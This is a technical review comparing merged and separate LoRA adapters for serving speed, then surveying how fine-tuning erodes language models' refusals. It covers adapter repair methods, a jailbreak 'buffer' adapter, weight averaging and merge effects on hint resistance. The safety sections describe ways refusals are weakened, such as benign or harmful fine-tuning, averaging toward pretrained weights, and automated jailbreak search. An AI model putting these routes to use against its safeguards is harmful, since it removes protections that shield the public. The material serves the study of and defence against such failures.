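Their caution is justified, because separate adapters can also slow prefill considerably. Tran and Yu profiled vLLM as it read 2,048 prompt tokens for four users with different adapters, on a 9-billion-weight model in FP8. The base model's multiplications took 22.6 ms on the H100, and the adapters' operations took 25.9 ms. Most of the adapter time went on the multiplication by B, which has to read and rewrite a layer's entire output for every token. This memory traffic is significant at this scale, although launch delays are minor. Operators of services with long prompts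 and short answers therefore cannot assume that a separate adapter will slow the service by only a few percent.

### Twenty adapters

The comparisons so far have been between one merged adapter and one separate adapter, and merging was faster every time. But serving several merged adapters requires a full copy of the model for each one.

Kliukovkin reviewed 62 multi-adapter serving systems. Among the 47 with a reported number of adapters in their main experiment, the median is 20, so twenty is a realistic number for comparing memory use. An 8-billion-weight model in BF16 takes up 16 GB, so twenty merged copies need 320 GB. That fills four 80 GB chips and leaves no room for data about users' conversations. A typical rank-16 adapter for such a model takes up about 80 MB in 16-bit precision. Twenty of them add 1.6 GB to one shared base model, for a total of about 18 GB, which fits easily on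 one chip.

The server can use the spare memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. A larger cache lets the server handle more conversations at once. Sharing one base model also lets it batch conversations that use different adapters. If twenty users need twenty different adapters, the server reads W once for all twenty, whereas with merged copies it has to read twenty different matrices, each for a single user.

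Sheng, Cao and colleagues reported an early measurement of the difference in *S-LoRA* (2023). They built a shared server that keeps all adapters in the host computer's main memory and copies the ones it needs onto the chip. Their comparison system merged each adapter into its own copy of Llama-7B and ran the copies side by side on one 80 GB chip. With five adapters, the shared server completed 8.05 requests per second and the merged copies completed 2.04. The merged copies ran out of memory at 100 adapters, while the shared server still completed 7.61 requests per second with 2,000. With only two adapters for a 13-billion-weight model, there was less to share and the gain was much smaller, at 4.49 requests per second against 3.83.

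Sharing a base model among separate adapters lowers throughput, even with current software. Tran and Yu measured total output on an H200 with 256 requests to Qwen3-8B in FP8. Without adapters, vLLM produced 10,742 tokens per second. One separate adapter lowered this by 29%, and 32 adapters lowered it by 57%. With EpiLoRA, the drop was also 29% for one adapter, because batches of this size are too large for its overlap, but only 44% for 32. Merging all 32 adapters could not achieve the adapter-free rate on the same chip, because 32 merged copies in FP8 would need about 256 GB, well over what one H200 can hold.

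### Switching between the two modes

An operator can also keep one copy of the model and switch adapters by merging and subtracting them, as Hu and colleagues suggested. Computing BA for a 4096 × 4096 matrix takes r × 4096 × 4096 multiplications, while a separate adapter takes r × 8192 per token. By this count, merging an adapter takes as much arithmetic as using it separately for 2,048 tokens, whatever the rank. Computing the product again for the subtraction doubles that to 4,096 tokens. Actual times differ because launch delays slow down a separate adapter and a merge also has to rewrite every weight.

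Sheng and colleagues timed this kind of switching against computing adapters separately, using the same server software for both methods on a 24 GB chip. For the merged method, the server merged an adapter before a batch and changed to another when too many requests were waiting. Merging was faster with one adapter, since the server had to merge only once, but slower with more than two. The chip sat partly idle during each switch, and requests for other adapters had to wait.

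Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *dLoRA* that always keeping adapters separate is also wasteful, so their server switches between merged and separate adapters according to demand. In their measurements, computing a rank-8 adapter took 38.9% as long as the base model's multiplication, though for a matrix 4,096 wide it requires less than half a percent as much arithmetic. They computed the adapters with a general-purpose PyTorch function, which was probably slower than purpose-built code would have been.

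At each step, dLoRA's scheduler computes the ratio of waiting requests for the most popular adapter to the size of an ordinary mixed batch, filled in order of arrival. If the ratio rises above an upper threshold, the server merges the popular adapter and serves only its requests. If it falls below a lower threshold, the server subtracts the adapter and returns to mixed batches. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching, and the scheduler adjusts them according to which mode would recently have been faster. Because requests for unpopular adapters could otherwise wait forever, an adapter gains credit each time the scheduler passes it over, and its requests move to the front once it has enough.

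Switching from separate to merged mode saves time only if the server stays in merged mode long enough. In an example with invented numbers, Wu and colleagues assume that a switch takes 100 ms, a merged step 50 ms and a separate step 100 ms. Switching then makes no difference to the total time after two steps and saves 50 ms after three. In a test with eight Llama-2-7B adapters on one chip, dLoRA's advantage over each fixed mode was larger on the traffic that suited that mode least. Its average latency was up to 3.9 times lower than with merging alone when requests were spread over many adapters, and up to 2.4 times lower than with separate adapters alone when a few adapters received most of the requests.

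### Uneven demand and mixed ranks

Real traffic may well be uneven enough for this to matter. According to Kliukovkin, research on LoRAServe, a 2025 system that distributes adapters over several servers, found that one language model had more than a thousand adapters in a single region and that the top five received over 70% of the requests. An operator with such traffic could merge each of the top five into its own copy of the base model and serve the rest from a shared base model.

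Adapters also differ in rank, and a batch step ends only when its slowest part is done, so requests with rank-8 adapters can wait for a single rank-128 adapter in the same batch. LoRAServe tries to avoid this by considering rank when it decides which adapters share a server, and reports up to twice the throughput of S-LoRA. Its developers relabelled the five adapters in their production trace as 50 to 200, so they partly assumed how popular each adapter was. The gain also includes the effect of balancing load between servers.

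The results of Sheng and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for mixing ranks on a single chip. With 2,000 adapters, their server completed 7.61 requests per second when every adapter had rank 8, and 6.71 when the ranks ranged from 8 to 64. Some of this 12% loss comes from the higher average rank. Their code was written to handle unequal ranks without padding the small adapters to the size of the largest.

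### Preparing an adapter for each request

The largest slowdown in production data comes from image generation. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 days of records from a commercial image service run by Alibaba in late 2024. The 52,993 requests without an adapter averaged 23.6 seconds, and the 14,112 with one adapter averaged 39.2 seconds, or 66% longer. Further adapters added much less time. Requests with two averaged 40.4 seconds, and those with three averaged 44.7.

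Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to loading the first adapter and merging it into the model's weights. Loading took an average of 4.4 seconds, out of a difference of 15.6. They did not time the merging, so no direct measurement accounts for the other 11.2 seconds. They also did not match the requests on other factors. People who use adapters may also choose slower base models, larger images or more processing steps, any of which would lengthen the average. Times for one-adapter requests varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.1 seconds, compared with 13.4 for requests without an adapter.

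If the explanation is right, the trace doesn't count against merging in general, because this service prepared adapters while customers waited. Someone who merges an adapter permanently does the same work once, before the first request arrives, and later requests run at the base model's speed. If the whole 15.6 seconds were preparation, spreading it over ten successive requests for the same adapter would add about 1.6 seconds to each, and spreading it over a thousand would add about 0.016 seconds. The preparation time per request depends on how often the server has to change adapters, which also decided the results in the S-LoRA and dLoRA experiments.

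### Why published speed-ups cannot be ranked

Developers of serving systems have reported improvements over vLLM ranging from a few percent to a factor of 57.9. Kliukovkin looked up what each of them had run and found that "vLLM" refers to at least five different set-ups in the 27 papers that use it for comparison. Three papers used two set-ups each, so the counts in the table add up to 30.

| What "vLLM" stood for | Papers | An example |
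|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own support for separate adapters | 17 | EpiLoRA |
| Adapters merged into the model, as full copies or on demand | 6 | S-LoRA, dLoRA |
| The base model with no adapters | 3 | Punica |
| vLLM beside a separate fine-tuning program, sharing the hardware | 3 | FlexLLM |
| A program the developers wrote to swap whole models in vLLM | 1 | DeltaZip |

The factor of 57.9 was reported for dLoRA, and it depends heavily on the system used for comparison. Wu and colleagues ran vLLM with a full copy of the model for every adapter, on 32 chips with a total of 2,560 GB of memory. For 128 adapters of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, the copies took up about 1,660 GB and fitted in memory, and dLoRA's throughput was up to 10.6 times vLLM's. For 128 adapters of the 13-billion-weight model, the copies needed about 3,330 GB, so vLLM had to keep moving models on and off the chips, and dLoRA's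 advantage rose to 53 times. The factor of 57.9 came from 32 adapters of the 70-billion-weight model, whose copies would not have fitted either. Most of the increase from 10.6 to 57.9 is therefore due to vLLM running out of memory on the chips.

The gains are mostly smaller when measured against vLLM's own support for separate adapters, which did not exist when the early systems came out. With 32 adapters, EpiLoRA's throughput was 5% to 9% higher than tuned vLLM's on seven of nine combinations of chip and model. LoRazor, another 2026 system, reached 3.02 times vLLM's request rate with 128 adapters but only 1.04 to 1.12 times with four. The speedup can therefore vary widely with the number of adapters, even against the same system.

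Differences in software version also make the timings hard to compare. The systems built on vLLM used versions from 0.1.3 to 0.30, and only 11 of the 39 papers that compare against a serving system state a version. The choice of chip can change which system is faster. With 32 adapters, TensorRT-LLM was 3% slower than EpiLoRA on an H100 but 5% faster on an H200. Kliukovkin found no public record of language model requests that shows which adapter each request used, so developers mostly have to test on invented traffic.

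### When each choice is faster

For a single adapter in steady use, a permanent merge is faster than a separate adapter on the same base model in the same number format. The advantage is largest when the server decodes for a few users at a time, the chip is fast, and the model is small or stored in few bits. On a busy server it is smaller but still considerable. One separate adapter reduced throughput by 29% on the H200, so a merged model would have produced about 1.4 times as many tokens. With software such as EpiLoRA and few simultaneous users, the advantage falls to around 10%, and an operator may well give that up to be able to swap adapters.

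When many adapters each receive little traffic, serving them from one shared base model is faster than merging each into its own copy, because the requests can share batches and the merged copies may not fit in memory. The number of adapters matters less than whether each one gets enough requests to keep its own copy busy. Thirty-two popular adapters might justify 32 merged copies on 32 chips, but it is better to serve three rarely used ones from a single base model. Merging on demand is a middle option that helps only if requests for the same adapter arrive in long runs.

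All of this assumes that the merged model can keep the base model's number format. Merging an ordinary adapter into a 4-bit model can erase much of the update. If the operator stores the merged model in 16 bits to preserve the update, each decoding step reads more bytes, nearly three times as many for Li and colleagues' Llama model. In the earlier example with assumed times, the merged BF16 model takes 100 units per token, while the NVFP4 model takes 53 even with a separate adapter. An operator with a 4-bit model and an adapter not trained for merging will therefore probably get faster answers by keeping them separate.

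## Safety tests of adapted models: what an adapter does to the base model's refusals

Safety tests of adapted models are harder to interpret than timings. Researchers usually test a base model, fine-tune it, and test it again. If they merge the adapter before the second test, the model may behave differently from the base both because of the adapter's update and because rounding during the merge changed that update.

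### Separating the adapter's effect from the merge's

Suppose a base model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a merged model complies with 30%. The rise of 28 points is the sum of two differences:

merged − base = (separate − base) + (merged − separate)

The first difference on the right is the effect of the update, and the second is that of the merge. If the separate adapter also gives 30%, the merge had no effect, and avoiding it would not make the model safer. If the separate adapter gives 45%, rounding during the merge erased part of a harmful update and made the model safer. If it gives 2%, the merge caused all the damage. Comparing only the base and merged models cannot distinguish these cases.

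Apart from rounding, a model behaves the same whether its adapter is merged or kept separate, so if refusals already drop with the separate adapter, the adapter's update caused the loss. Measuring the effect of merging requires testing the same adapter in both forms. Most published safety tests compare the base model with the adapted model, and that difference is large.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

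In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might compete with that training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues measured the effect on eight open chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026).

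Cao and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices at a learning rate of 0.0002, using 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds. They then gave each adapted model 288 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had another language model judge whether each answer tried to fulfil the request. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models complied with.

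| Base model | Before | After Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca | After GSM8K | After MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
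| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

General instruction data raised compliance in every run, while the two narrower datasets mostly did not change it. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose refusals weakened after training on GSM8K in all three runs. Compliance varied by a median of 5 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, and by 26 points in one case, so a single training run is weak evidence of how safe a recipe is.

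Cao and colleagues do not state whether they merged the adapters before testing, but merging is unlikely to have caused the rise in compliance. Their learning rate was more than 300 times the peak rate in Abacus.AI's experiment, so BF16 rounding would have erased a much smaller share of the update. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the instruction datasets, keeping the weights in 32 bits, so there was no adapter to merge. Compliance still rose, to 54–84% for Llama-3.1-8B and 41–71% for Qwen3-8B, mostly higher than with adapters.

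Other tests also found that fine-tuning weakens refusals, but the size of the effect varied widely. Training on GSM8K did no harm to Llama-3.1-8B, but *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised the share of harmful answers from 19% to 33% in the slightly older Llama-3-8B, on a different set of requests. The topic of the training data is also a poor predictor of harm. MedQA was harmless in Cao's tests, but *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that training Llama-3-8B on conversations between patients and doctors raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.2% to 38.9%. This may be because conversations resemble general instruction data more than exam questions do. However, training on the same conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance only from 5.9% to 9.8%.

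*Skin-Deep* (2026) reports the most alarming figures. After fine-tuning on 25 harmless examples, six of seven models complied with every harmful request in the test, and the seventh complied with 96%. Qwen-2.5-14B's compliance rose from 0% to 100% after ten examples. These rates are hard to reconcile with Cao's, where most models still refused most requests after 1,600 examples. The tests clearly measure different things, since the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 30% in one and 0.7% in the other.

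Harmful training examples weaken refusals faster and more reliably than harmless ones. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 70% for Gemma-2-2B and to between 72% and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B. When Ham and colleagues replaced 100 of their 1,000 mathematics examples with harmful ones, the share of harmful answers rose from 33% to 75%. A company that lets customers upload training data may unknowingly receive a similar mixture.

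### What the update changes inside the model

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or it may still distinguish them but act on the difference less. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple formulas that compute a score, here for harmfulness, from the numbers inside the model at one point in the text. They fitted the probes on each base model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

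They applied the probe to each model at two points. At the last token of the user's request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of the base model's in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The second point was the last token before the answer, after the standard text that marks the start of the assistant's turn. There, a median of 38% of the separation remained in models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and 87% in the others. Less separation remained in models whose compliance had risen more.

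Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for these losses. The models still contain the information that a request is harmful, but it has less influence on how their answers begin. However, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. On requests from collections that the probes had not been fitted to, the separation at the end of the request also shrank, to a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

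The change comes early in training, so stopping a little sooner would not have prevented it. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, half of the separation before the answer was gone after 25 of the 200 training steps, and compliance had risen 9 points, out of an eventual 22-point rise.

### Keeping an update within the directions of safety training

Several repair methods edit a finished adapter. They rely on the difference between the base model and the pretrained model it came from:

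V = W_base − W_pretrained

V is the total change that instruction and safety tuning made to a weight matrix. The methods treat its main directions as safe. They keep the part of the adapter's update that lies within those directions and remove or shrink the rest.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced the simplest version, SafeLoRA. For each layer, the method compares the update Δ = sBA with CΔ, where C is a matrix that projects onto the directions of V. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ, it replaces Δ with CΔ, and otherwise it leaves Δ unchanged. For example, if safety tuning changed only a layer's first output and Δ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), projection keeps the first row and sets the second to zero. The cosine similarity is 2/√13, or about 0.55, so the method replaces Δ if τ is 0.6 but not if τ is 0.5.

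Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced this all-or-nothing choice with gradual shrinking. A weight matrix has an input side and an output side, so they split the update into four blocks, according to whether it lies within the directions of V on both sides, on one, or on neither. The block that lies within them on both sides stays as it is. They multiply each of the others by

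γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and E_ref is the energy of the untouched block plus 5% of the total. If the untouched block has energy 4 and the others have 1, 1 and 4, then E_ref is 4.5. The two small blocks keep 82% of their size and the large one 53%. If the untouched block had only 5% of the total energy and one other block had the rest, that block would keep less than 10%. The method then compresses the result back into two thin matrices of the original rank, so the repaired adapter can still be merged or kept separate.

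The tests of CSULoRA and SafeLoRA used rank-16 adapters trained on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones, because the effect of harmless data alone had proved too inconsistent. On Llama-3.2-3B, the unrepaired adapter raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2.7% to 60.6%. CSULoRA reduced the share to 1.7%, but it also removed about 4 of the 9 points that training had added to the model's instruction-following score. With SafeLoRA, the share was 62.1%. On Gemma-3-4B, the share was 48.9% with the unrepaired adapter, 1.4% with CSULoRA and 4.0% with SafeLoRA, and neither method lowered the task score.

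SafeLoRA may have failed on the Llama model because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues left its threshold at the default of 0.5. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 for Llama and Qwen models. In Ham's tests, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the share of harmful answers from 29.9% to 21.6% but also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. CSULoRA is more convenient because it has no threshold to tune, but the evidence for it comes from two small models with one training run each. The test also counted any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, whether or not it was harmful.

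Both methods have the same logical gap, because the update −V, which would undo the safety tuning completely, lies within the directions they preserve. A low-rank adapter cannot reproduce all of −V, but it could contain part of it, and neither formula would shrink that part.

### Adding a second adapter that restores refusals

Ham and colleagues take a different approach, Buffer-and-Reinforce, for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It uses three adapters. The company first trains a buffer adapter on harmful answers, so that the model complies with almost any request while the buffer is attached. It then freezes the buffer, trains the customer's adapter alongside it, and removes the buffer.

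Making a model unsafe before fine-tuning can help keep it safe because a model that already gives harmful answers has little to learn from harmful examples. Training changes weights in proportion to the gradient of the error, and such a model makes little error on those examples, while mathematics problems still produce their usual gradients. Ham and colleagues checked this by measuring how far the gradients in the first half of Llama-3-8B pointed against a direction learned from safety training. Both harmful examples and mathematics problems pushed against that direction in the ordinary base model, but the effect was close to zero for both when the model was already jailbroken.

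A third adapter, which the company trains to bring back refusals while the buffer is attached, then joins the customer's. With U for the customer's update and R for the reinforcing one, the final weights are

W + ½(U + R̃), where R̃ = (I − αQQᵀ)R

The columns of Q span the outputs that U can affect, and QQᵀR is the part of R that affects those outputs. With α at 0.1, the formula removes a tenth of this part to reduce interference between the two adapters. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with 1,000 customer examples, a tenth of them harmful.

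| Version | Harmful answers (%) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.2 | 62.8 |
| Customer's adapter, no defence | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 26.0 | 72.8 |
| Buffer during training, nothing added after | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Buffer and reinforcing adapter, overlap kept | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Buffer and reinforcing adapter, overlap reduced | 8.4 | 77.5 |

The buffer accounts for most of the effect, and removing the overlap raises accuracy by 3.5 points and harmful answers by 3.7 points. Ham and colleagues also report a less favourable pair of figures for SafeLoRA, 18.0% harmful answers and 63.3% accuracy, from an unusual variant that projects the customer's update onto the directions of the reinforcing adapter. That projection removed almost all of the update, and the resulting model scored about the same as the base model on both tests. The fair comparison is therefore with SafeLoRA's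 other figures, 26.0% harmful answers and 72.8% accuracy.

The method also worked on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-4B, which gave harmful answers 3.0% and 5.5% of the time. It protects less well against carefully crafted prompts. TAP and PAIR, two automated methods that search for persuasive wordings, still obtained harmful answers 20% and 27% of the time. The company must also guard the buffer, since anyone who obtains it can use it to jailbreak the base model. Because the company has to control the training, the buffer doesn't help someone who downloads a finished adapter, unlike SafeLoRA and CSULoRA, which need only the adapter and the two reference models.

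### Whether safety has directions of its own

SafeLoRA and CSULoRA rely on the assumption that the directions of V are specifically related to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of V. Both updates had more effect along these directions than along the same number of random ones, whereas safe directions should have filtered out harm. On Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness score was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions and 2.80 before fine-tuning.

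The difference from random directions is small, but a safety filter needs a large difference of the opposite sign. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update and less with the reverse of V, although the harmful update and the reverse of V both make the model less safe. They conclude that the main directions of V are the ones along which any training has a strong effect. When they trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and tried to filter out the harm, both usefulness and harmfulness fell.

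This is a serious objection to the theory behind the repairs, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge it, describing their safety directions as a proxy that may be noisy or entangled with other learning. It does not refute their results. Two findings that seem to contradict the objection are compatible with it. Cao's probes separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but they do so along one fitted direction, and two groups can differ along one direction while most of their variation overlaps. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that refusal training with LoRA produces an update largely orthogonal to the original model's transformations. This shows that a developer can add safety in a separate place, which bears on whether safety should have its own adapter, but not that existing models store it that way.

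A simpler explanation for CSULoRA's success is that it makes the update smaller. The obvious control is to shrink the whole update by the same amount, regardless of direction, and see whether refusals recover equally well. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compare their method with five others, but not with this control.

### An adapter at partial strength

Uniform shrinking needs no safety directions and no second adapter. The weights become

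W + λsBA

with λ between 0 and 1. At 0 this is the base model, and at 1 it is the fully adapted one. The same weights result from averaging the two models, because (1 − λ)W + λ(W + sBA) = W + λsBA. With a separate adapter, an operator can change λ at run time by changing the scaling factor. A merge fixes it.

Farn and colleagues tested this on adapters trained for four harmless tasks, choosing λ by the task score alone. With the adapter trained on medical conversations, the fully adapted Llama-3-8B complied with 38.9% of the harmful requests in one test set, and the partial version complied with 4.1%. The task score stayed at 0.57, and the best values of λ were around 0.5 to 0.6. With the adapter trained on reasoning problems, the partial version reduced compliance from 14.8% to 6.4% and raised the task score from 0.68 to 0.69. The base model scored 0.61 on that task. Compliance remained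 above the base model's 1.2% in all four tasks.

Applying about half of an update can therefore keep most of the new skill and avoid most of the harm. One possible reason is that refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, while skill grows more gradually and levels off. If the full update pushes a request just past the point where the model stops refusing, half of it may not. Farn and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their evidence on medical skill is also weak, because they scored answers by their similarity to reference answers. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that this measure barely distinguished base models from fine-tuned ones on the tasks they tried. The reasoning result is more convincing because it comes from a benchmark with correct answers.

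The gains were smaller elsewhere. For Gemma-2B, the rate fell from 7.0% to 4.6%, compared with 3.0% for the base model. All of these adapters were trained on harmless data, and Buffer-and-Reinforce might be less effective on an adapter trained mainly on harmful examples. The method also applies the customer's update at half strength, because its formula averages two adapters. Some of the benefit may come from that alone. Ham and colleagues don't list a version that uses only the customer's adapter at half strength, so their comparisons can't rule this out.

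Merging an adapter at partial strength can also lose more of its update to rounding. At λ = 0.5, an update entry of 0.6 rounding steps shrinks to 0.3 and disappears in the merge, although at full strength it would have changed the stored weight. An operator who picks λ by testing the unmerged adapter and then merges it may get a weaker adapter than the one tested.

### Averaging back towards the pretrained model

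A similar-looking formula leads somewhere else entirely:

(1 − λ)W_pretrained + λW_base = W_base − (1 − λ)V

Applying an adapter at partial strength moves the adapted model back towards a base model that has had safety tuning, but averaging that base model's weights with those it had before instruction tuning moves it towards a model that has not. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) used this averaging to correct overconfidence, since instruction tuning makes models much surer of their answers without making them more often right. The averaging reduced overconfidence, and on some benchmarks the averaged models were more accurate than either of the original models.

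They also ran two safety-related tests. ToxiGen tests for toxic language about social groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that would help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and a higher score means more of that knowledge.

| Share of the base model (λ) | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
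| 1 (base model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Averaging Gemma's weights a tenth of the way back to their values before tuning removed 28 of the 43 points that tuning had added to its ToxiGen score. Its instruction-following score fell by only a point or two, so a test of usefulness alone would have shown almost nothing wrong.

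The flat WMDP scores are less reassuring than they look, because models acquire hazardous knowledge mostly in pretraining, so both parent models already had it and averaging could unlock little more. Models' trained refusal to share this knowledge protects the public, but neither test measures it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that no averaged model is less safe than the pretrained one, which anybody can already download. Their figures for Qwen do not quite support this, since several averages scored slightly worse than the pretrained model on both tests. The averaged models are also better at following instructions than the pretrained one, which makes their knowledge easier to use.

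The two kinds of averaging are easy to confuse in practice, because developers often publish the pretrained model under the name "base". Suppose someone wants to halve an adapter's strength and averages the adapted model with that file by mistake. The result is

½(W_base + sBA) + ½W_pretrained = W_pretrained + ½V + ½sBA

which halves the adapter as intended, and halves the safety tuning with it.

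## Paired tests: the same adapter merged and separate

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, which Gupta, Zhang and Jin completed in October 2026, contains the only large test of a safety-related behaviour with the same adapters merged and separate. They were studying training methods and compared the two forms to check whether their measurements on merged weights were sound.

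### Resisting misleading hints

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. Gupta and colleagues applied four consistency training methods to Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BCT trains on the model's output text, ACT on its internal activations and AttCT on its attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. All four methods trained rank-8 adapters on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Training several variants with three random seeds each produced 51 adapters to compare.

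Before looking at the comparison, the researchers set a rule for accepting a merged result. The merged and separate versions had to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and each of three main rates could differ by at most 0.02 between them. Two of the rates measure how often the model follows a misleading hint, one for the type of hint used in training and the other for five other types. Both count only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The third rate is accuracy without hints.

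Only 3 of the 51 adapters passed, all of them on Gemma. Agreement between the merged and separate versions ranged from 0.924 to 0.991, so merging changed about 31 to 259 answers per adapter. The rule allowed 34. At least 47 of the 48 failures failed the agreement condition. The rates mostly changed very little, and apart from RMCT, no method's average changed by more than 0.016 on any of them.

RMCT lost part of its effect on both models after merging. The table shows how often the model followed misleading hints. The last column gives the rise after merging as a share of the reduction from training. This share is approximate for the other hint types because the merge comparison came before a small correction to the scoring.

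| Model and hint type | Before training | RMCT, separate | Rise after merging | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained type | 0.490 | 0.091 | 0.033 | 8% |
| Gemma, other types | 0.546 | 0.282 | 0.059 | 22% |
| Llama, trained type | 0.555 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 3% |
| Llama, other types | 0.421 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 11% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that BF16 rounding erased part of RMCT's small, spread-out update, but they don't report how much of it reached the merged weights. A low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the ACT adapters for Gemma in this comparison had the same learning rate as RMCT, and merging moved their average rates by no more than 0.005. However, ACT trained for about 1,200 steps and RMCT for only about 300, so RMCT's update may have been smaller. Merging could also undo more of RMCT's effect, since RMCT had reduced the following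 of other hint types by 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for ACT.

After the check, Gupta and colleagues re-ran their adapter results with separate adapters, except for one replication that used another team's merged pipeline. They also selected the learning rates again, and two of the ten changed. They had also changed the scoring method for those two, so merging may not be the cause.

The comparison covers only models that are small by current standards, single-letter answers and the BF16 format. Resisting hints is also a different skill from refusing harmful requests. Still, the comparison shows that an ordinary BF16 merge can measurably weaken a trained safety behaviour without removing it.

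### How many changed answers are noise

A 99% agreement rule needs a baseline for how often two runs of the same separate adapter disagree, and Gupta and colleagues don't report one. But when they regenerated some answers at greater length, they checked that the first 16 tokens matched the stored ones, which suggests that their runs were repeatable.

With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, repeating a run on the same machine often produces the same output, but this can't be assumed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from each of two BF16 models and got identical text every time. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, only 100 of 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts produced identical output.

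A perfectly repeatable run is too strict a baseline for a merge, because a merged model does its calculations in a different order from a separate adapter. This alone can change its text, as it did between Tran and Yu's ways of running one adapter. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and changed only how the computer grouped or padded the work. This altered 60% to 69% of outputs of up to 128 tokens, while a plain rerun altered none of 60. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran the same BF16 weights of a 1.1-billion-weight model with 16-bit and with 32-bit arithmetic, and the outputs matched only 42% of the time. These percentages don't carry over to the hint tests, whose one-letter answers have far fewer places to diverge, but some of the 48 failures could be this kind of numerical noise.

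The number of answers that change can be much larger than the net change in the rate. Kaya tested 8-bit versions of three chat models on harmful requests, with the first words of a compliant reply already supplied. The verdict on the reply changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but most of the changes cancelled out, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

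With RMCT, the changes from merging did not cancel out. Gemma's rate for other hint types is based on roughly 700 test items, so a rise of 0.059 means about 40 more wrong answers. If merging had flipped 50 answers at random, the net change would typically be about 7, the square root of 50. The actual rise is much larger, and both hint-following rates rose on both models. Noise could explain much of the disagreement between merged and separate adapters in the other methods, but it is a poor explanation for RMCT.

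To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the stored weights, a researcher could add a control that runs the model with W + sBA computed in 32 bits and left unrounded. Any difference between this control and the separate adapter would come from the order of calculation, and any further difference in the BF16 file would come from rounding the weights.

### Paired tests of other abilities

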